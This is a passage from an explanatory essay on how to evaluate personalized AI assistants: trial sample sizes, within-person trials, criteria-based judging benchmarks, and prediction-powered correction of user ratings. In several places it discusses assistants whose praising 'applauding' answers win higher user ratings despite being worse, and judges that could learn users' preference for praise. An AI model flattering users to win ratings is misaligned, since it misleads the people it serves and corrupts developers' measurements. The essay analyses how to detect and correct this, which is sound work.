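Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed, and small differences are realistic. In a classroom trial, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025), students solved 66.2% of new problems after help from an AI tutor and 60.7% after help from human tutors alone. If each student had attempted one problem, the rule would require about 1,200 students in each group. The trial had 165 in all, so its estimate is uncertain even with several problems per student.

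For outcomes on a continuous scale, the rule becomes n ≈ 16 / (d/SD)², where SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's results vary. Scores on Contractor and Reyes's first test had a standard deviation of about 26 points, so a gain of 7.2 points is 0.28 standard deviations. Detecting that reliably takes about 200 students per group, but they had 211 in total. Adjusting for what students already know can reduce the number needed, while testing several outcomes at once increases it. For an effect of 0.30 standard deviations, the rule gives about 180 people per condition, but Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 because they wanted a 90% chance of detecting the effect and corrected for multiple tests.

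Everyday behaviour varies even more. *Bloom* (2025) compared an activity coach that used a language model with a version that didn't. It measured activity in MET-minutes, which weight each minute of exercise by how strenuous it is. Activity rose by 334 MET-minutes with the language model and 346 without it, but the standard deviations of these changes were 505 and 966. Detecting an extra 100 MET-minutes, roughly half an hour of walking, would take about 950 people per group.

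Comparing answers by ratings takes far fewer users than comparing them by outcomes. In the earlier illustration, the applauding answer was rated 0.4 points higher, with a standard deviation of 1, so the same rule gives 100 users per answer. A developer can collect those ratings in an afternoon, but the wrong answer gets the higher rating. Measuring the outcomes that would correct this error may take thousands of users and several months.

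Some outcomes also go missing. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), a trial of an AI tutor for school science, 929 students took the first test but only 644 took the last. The control group lost 33.2% of its students and the tutored group lost 27.7%. Among the students who remained, the tutored group scored 2.56 marks higher. If the missing tutored students would have scored the same on average as the tutored students who stayed, the missing control students would have had to average nearly eight marks more than the control students who stayed to erase that gain. That is unlikely, but if the gain were smaller, the missing scores could change the conclusion.

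### An average is not a fit

Suppose a developer recruits 3,200 founders and finds that a personalized assistant raises the success rate from 50% to 55%. The five-point gain could mean that personalization helped 5% of founders and harmed nobody, or that it helped 25% and harmed 20%. Each founder used only one version of the assistant, so nobody knows how any of them would have done with the other.

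Comparing groups of similar users narrows this down a little but requires a much larger test. If half the founders are cautious and half are bold, testing whether personalization helps one half five points more than the other takes about four times as many people, or 6,400 with each version. The result would still describe cautious founders in general rather than this particular founder.

### Repeated trials on one person

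Sometimes two versions of an assistant can be compared using a single user. In a within-person trial, known in medicine as an N-of-1 trial, the user tries both versions several times in random order. For example, a user who wants help planning their working week could toss a coin each Monday to decide whether they get a personalized plan or a generic one, then count on Friday the tasks they finished. Stable differences between people, such as skill or ambition, don't affect the comparison because the same person tries both versions.

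Measuring a person repeatedly doesn't show which version of an assistant suits them better if they use only one. Akbulut and colleagues surveyed their participants on five days, but each person used a single version throughout, so the data show only how opinions of that version changed.

The number of repetitions again depends on ordinary variation. If weeks come in pairs, one with each kind of plan, the user needs roughly 8 × SD² / d² pairs, where SD is now the spread of the differences within pairs and d is the benefit to be detected. If two otherwise similar weeks typically differ by four tasks, detecting a benefit of four tasks takes about eight pairs, or 16 weeks, and detecting a benefit of two takes about 32 pairs, or more than a year. When the outcome is either success or failure, telling a 50% success rate from an 80% one takes about 40 attempts with each version. A single user can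 therefore detect large differences between assistants, but rarely small ones.

These trials work under fairly narrow conditions. The task has to recur, and its result has to arrive before the next round. The effect of one version also has to fade before the user tries the other. If the personalized plan comes first, a method learned from it in week one may still help in week two, which makes the generic plan look better than it is. Learning is an extreme case because a student can't forget the first explanation before hearing the second. Researchers can use a new topic of similar difficulty each time, but differences between topics then add variation to the results. Users should also not know which version they have, which is hard to arrange if the personalized version mentions details such as their children.

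Recipes, exercise reminders, study sessions and routine code often meet these conditions, but the founder's resignation doesn't.

If many users each complete such a trial, researchers can also learn how much people differ in what helps them. Each user needs several rounds with both versions, since a single good week could be luck. Repeated trials would fill the gap left by the plan study, which could have used questions of equal difficulty in place of a second attempt at the same question. If everyone did best with the same kind of plan, there would be no reason to personalize plans to help users succeed, although users might still enjoy having their favourite.

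### When there is nothing to measure

Outcomes can't always show whether a response fits its user. A user may prefer a dry tone to a cheerful one when both answers contain the same facts and lead to the same action. The outcome would then be the same, so only the user's opinion can show which answer suits them better.

Consolation is harder to judge by its outcome. Someone who writes to an assistant on the night after their father's funeral may have no goal beyond getting through the evening. A researcher could measure their mood or sleep two weeks later, but grief would affect both far more than any message would. Sadness would not mean that the message had failed, and only the user could say whether it had helped.

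## Can the judgment be divided between the user, outsiders and outcome data?

Even when only the user knows what a response should do for them, someone else can do part of the judging. A user can describe their needs before seeing any response and leave the scoring to an outsider. Developers can also collect immediate ratings from many users and check a small sample of those ratings against outcomes. For example, the would-be founder can say how much money is in the account, an outsider can check whether a response considers that amount, and developers can check later whether the money lasted.

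### Criteria written before the answer

On StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, people usually post a short question followed by a description of their situation and what they want to know. Salemi and Zamani (2025), in *LaMP-QA*, turned such posts into a test of personalized answers. The assistant sees the short question and can draw on the person's earlier posts, but doesn't see the description. One language model extracts from the description the points a good answer should address, about five per question in the test set. Another scores the answer on each point from 0 to 2. With n points, the overall score is

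score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / 2n

Suppose that before reading any answer, the founder writes that they have six months of savings, can't miss a rent payment, want to know what to do first and hate being lectured. The scores below are invented.

| Founder's criterion | Candid answer | Applauding answer |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the six months of savings into account | 2 | 0 |
| Considers how to pay the rent | 2 | 0 |
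| Suggests first steps | 0 | 2 |
| Doesn't lecture | 1 | 2 |
| Overall score | 5/8 = 0.63 | 4/8 = 0.50 |

Calling the founder brave earns the applauding answer nothing here, because the founder doesn't score it and praise isn't one of the criteria.

Salemi and Zamani have another reason for preferring criteria to a choice between answers. People shown only a few answers may not choose what they really want, because they haven't seen others that might suit them better. Researchers can also apply the same criteria to answers from later models without asking the user again.

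To check that the earlier posts were specific to each person, Salemi and Zamani gave the assistants posts from either the asker or a random user. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.468 on average with no posts, 0.471 with the asker's posts and 0.374 with a stranger's. The asker's posts barely improved on having none, so their large lead over a stranger's posts came mostly from the stranger's posts lowering the score. The score rose to 0.534 when they added a model trained to predict the criteria from the question and the asker's posts.

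### Needs that the user didn't mention

If the founder had left out the savings and the rent, only the last two rows of the table would remain. The candid answer would then score 0.25, and the applauding answer would score the maximum of 1. Salemi and Zamani acknowledge that people may leave out needs or not know what to expect from an answer. Their method doesn't penalize an answer for missing a need that the person never mentioned.

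A professional could fill some of these gaps. A financial adviser might add a standard question about how long the money will last, and the founder could remove any question that didn't apply. The founder could also mark which criteria matter most, since the formula counts them all equally and missing the rent is much worse than hearing a lecture.

The formula also does not penalize irrelevant material. A long answer that touches on everything can score well even if the user wanted a short one, unless the user listed length as a criterion.

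The model that extracts the criteria can also make mistakes, but this seems to be a small problem when people describe their needs clearly. Two annotators checked the criteria for 100 questions against the descriptions and rated them 4.9 out of 5 on average. However, Salemi and Zamani had already excluded questions whose descriptions lacked detail, and the annotators hadn't asked the questions themselves. The score therefore doesn't apply to criteria that a model infers from someone's history. If a developer infers criteria because users won't write them, the errors found in user profiles can reappear in the criteria.

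### Can a judge apply someone else's criteria?

Salemi and Zamani also had people read 100 descriptions and choose which of two personalized answers better met the need. When a model scored the answers criterion by criterion, it picked the same answer as people 73% of the time, compared with 58% when it gave each answer a single overall score. With 100 examples, each figure is uncertain by about nine or ten percentage points.

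The judge was Qwen 2.5, with 32 billion parameters. A version with half a billion parameters agreed with people only 48% of the time and gave an average score of 0.94, while the larger one gave 0.44. A developer who chose the smaller judge to save money would conclude that the answers met nearly every need.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used the criteria to test reward models and LLM judges. For each of LaMP-QA's 2,830 test questions, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the person's criteria and another that deliberately avoided them. Five annotators scored the answers from 1 to 5 and explained any faults. The researchers used these comments to regenerate faulty answers for 156 questions in the first round and 26 in the second. The table shows the range of average scores across three subject areas.

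| Answer | Factuality | Relevance | Helpfulness | Personal criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the criteria | 4.94–4.99 | 4.97–4.99 | 4.89–4.97 | 4.84–4.93 |
| Avoided the criteria | 4.55–4.72 | 4.50–4.63 | 4.30–4.55 | 1.44–1.49 |

The largest difference between the two answers, by far, is how well they suit the person. Ma and colleagues say it is the only difference, but the answers that avoided the criteria were also about 0.3 to 0.7 points worse on general quality.

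This may help explain why judges did fairly well without any information about the person. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the intended answer 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between personal criteria and what most people want. Style may also have contributed, since simple classifiers given only features such as sentence length and punctuation could tell the two kinds of answer apart 61% to 65% of the time. But paraphrasing the answers changed the accuracy of six reward models by no more than about two points, so exact wording was probably not the main clue.

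Given the person's criteria, Gemini was right 98% to 99% of the time. It had written both answers, which may have made the task easier. But Qwen 2.5, also given the criteria, agreed with the annotators on 97.5% of the pairs. The same model had agreed with people on only 73% of LaMP-QA's pairs, probably because both answers in those pairs were written to meet the person's needs. Developers usually face that harder comparison, since they seldom need to choose between a good answer and one deliberately written to avoid the user's needs.

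A reward model that does well on the benchmark may not be better at choosing answers. In another test, six reward models each picked the answer they rated highest out of 16 answers to a question, and Qwen scored their picks against the person's criteria. The picks of the reward model with the lowest benchmark accuracy scored second highest. The rank correlation between the two tests was 0.26, which is too weak with six models to show that one predicts the other.

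### Users who also score some answers

*Bespoke* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) asked users to judge answers as well as supply criteria. For three weeks, thirty people each used a new Google account for their ordinary web searches and conversations with Gemini, which produced 2,870 sessions. Each then wrote five short questions, along with a fuller description of what they wanted to know. Gemini guessed several other meanings for each question and wrote an answer for every interpretation, including the correct one. The person who wrote the question scored these answers from 1 to 5 on need, depth, tone and style of explanation, and gave reasons.

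GPT-5 then judged other answers to the same questions, using the person's description, scores and reasons. On 300 answers, its scores correlated with the person's own at 0.85 on average, compared with 0.46 for a judge given no information about the person. Without the written reasons, the correlation was still 0.81, so most of the improvement came from the description of the need and the scored examples.

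These judges did much better than the ones tested on MyScholarQA, which couldn't reliably predict users' complaints from the users' papers. One likely reason is that GPT-5 had information about what the person wanted from this question. The answers were also easier to tell apart, because Gemini had written some of them for the wrong need. GPT-5 also had the person's scores for other answers to the same question, so the study doesn't show how well it would predict their scores for answers to a new question.

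Scoring need and tone separately revealed a difference that one overall rating could have hidden. Without user history, the six search assistants that Kim and colleagues tested averaged 75 to 81 out of 100 on tone but only 44 to 52 on need. A profile drawn from the relevant parts of the user's history raised the need scores to between 54 and 59. *BESPOKE*, as published at ICML in 2026, concludes that assistants can tailor answers well when users state their needs but have trouble inferring them from real histories.

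However, a judge that learns from users' scores can also learn their preference for praise. Developers could reduce this problem by using the person's scores only to judge tone and style, and using the description written beforehand to judge whether the response meets the person's needs.

### Checking cheap ratings against a few outcomes

A developer with a huge number of immediate ratings may be able to find out what happened to only a few hundred users. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, provide a way to combine the two. They designed it for scientists with many predictions from a machine-learning system and few real measurements, and it builds on older methods from survey sampling. Here, the ratings serve as the predictions, and the developer follows up a random sample of users to measure how far off the ratings are:

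corrected estimate = average rating + average of (outcome − rating) in the sample

Suppose users rate 100,000 answers and call 80% of them helpful. The developer picks 400 of these at random and later finds out whether each one helped.

| User's immediate rating | Answer helped | Answer didn't help | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 220 | 100 | 320 |
| Unhelpful | 28 | 52 | 80 |
| Total | 248 | 152 | 400 |

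"Helpful" and "helped" count as 1, and their opposites as 0. The rating was too high for 100 answers and too low for 28, so the average difference, outcome minus rating, is (28 − 100) / 400 = −0.18. The corrected estimate is 0.80 − 0.18 = 0.62, or 62%.

The developer doesn't need to know why the ratings were wrong. Some users may have enjoyed the praise and others may have misjudged the facts, but the gap includes both kinds of error. Without the correction, the 100,000 ratings would give an estimate of 80%, which is 18 points too high even though its standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is only 0.13 points.

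The correction applies only to whether the answer helped, not to matters of taste such as tone.

### When do the ratings add anything?

In this example, the developer could have ignored the ratings. The 400 outcomes alone also give 248 / 400 = 62%, with a standard error of 2.4 points. The standard error of the corrected estimate is

√(variance of the gaps / 400 + variance of the ratings / 100,000) = √(0.2876 / 400 + 0.16 / 100,000) ≈ 0.027

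or 2.7 points, so adding the 100,000 ratings made the estimate slightly less precise.

The ratings do contain some information, since 69% of the answers that users called helpful did help, compared with 35% of those they called unhelpful. But the formula treats each rating as a prediction of certain success or certain failure, which greatly overstates how informative it is. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the sample is a small part of the whole, the method helps only if twice the covariance between ratings and outcomes (a measure of how much they vary together) is larger than the variance of the ratings. Here, twice the covariance is 0.108 and the variance is 0.16, so the condition is not met.

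*PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying the ratings by a weight:

corrected estimate = weight × average rating + average of (outcome − weight × rating) in the sample

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the ratings. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased, even when the ratings are biased. The best weight in this example is about 0.34, the difference between the two success rates, 69% and 35%.

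The table also shows a hypothetical case with more informative ratings. Users still call 320 of the 400 answers helpful and 248 still help, but none of the 80 they call unhelpful do.

| Method | Standard error with the original ratings | Standard error with more informative ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 400 outcomes alone | 2.4 points | 2.4 points |
| Outcomes and ratings, weight of 1 | 2.7 points | 1.9 points |
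| Outcomes and ratings, best weight | 2.3 points | 1.9 points |

With the original ratings, even the best weight gives only as much precision as about 430 outcomes would without ratings. The developer would need well over 600 outcomes without ratings to match the precision that the more informative ratings make possible.

The developer also has to estimate the best weight from the sample, which adds error when the sample is small. *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives a rule of thumb for one version of the method, based on normally distributed data. With n outcomes, the correlation between ratings and outcomes should be above 1/√(n/2 − 2), which is about 0.07 for 400 outcomes and 0.35 for 20. The original ratings in the example have a correlation of about 0.28, so they would help a little with 400 outcomes but probably not with 20.

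An LLM's evaluation can also serve as the easily collected measure, in place of a user's rating. Song and colleagues describe using LLM evaluations this way and correcting them with a small number of human annotations. A developer could have an LLM judge score every answer against the user's written criteria, then use the 400 outcomes to check whether those scores predict success better than thumbs ratings do. This would also cover users who never rate anything. But the developer shouldn't train the judge on the same 400 outcomes. Song and colleagues call this "double-dipping" and show that it makes an estimate look more precise than it is.

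The developer needs a new sample for each new version of the assistant, because the gap between ratings and outcomes may change. In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, two assistants had almost the same immediate ratings but very different results for users. Comparing two versions is also less precise than measuring one. If each estimate has a standard error of 2.3 points, the difference between them has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so the developer couldn't be confident about a gap of less than six or seven points.

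### What happens if some users don't reply?

The method needs a representative sample, and a random sample may stop being representative once some people ignore the follow-up. Suppose three-quarters of the users who got a helpful answer reply, but only half of the others do. The developer would then hear from 262 of the 400 users, of whom 186 (71%) would report that the answer had helped. The average gap between outcome and rating among those 262 users would be −0.11 instead of −0.18.

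With a weight of 1, the corrected estimate is about 69%, seven points too high. Its 95% interval, about 63% to 75%, doesn't include the true figure. Following up more users with the same pattern of replies would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Song and colleagues found that when missing data depend on the outcome itself, every method they tested is biased, including using the outcomes alone.

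The problem is easier to fix if only the first rating affects whether users reply. For example, users who gave a thumbs-down may be less willing to answer a later message. The developer can calculate the success rate for each rating and weight it by that rating's original share: 0.8 × 69% + 0.2 × 35% ≈ 62%. But this still relies on the risky "missing at random" assumption, now that users who gave the same rating have the same success rate whether or not they reply.

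If the developer instead contacted 100 users and nearly all of them replied, the standard error would be about 4.9 points. That is twice as large as with 400 complete outcomes, but the estimate would have little of the seven-point bias.

### What developers say they use

OpenAI already has the easily collected ratings that such a method needs, and uses them alongside automated evaluations and expert testers. But in its posts about the withdrawn GPT-4o update, it didn't explain how it would measure the long-term satisfaction it promised to give more weight, and it didn't compare users' ratings with later outcomes.

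The Anthropic-led study of conversations with Claude compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with signs of actual harm, but it relied on what users revealed in the conversation, which can't replace following up a random sample. The study analyzed past conversations and doesn't describe how Anthropic decides which model to release.
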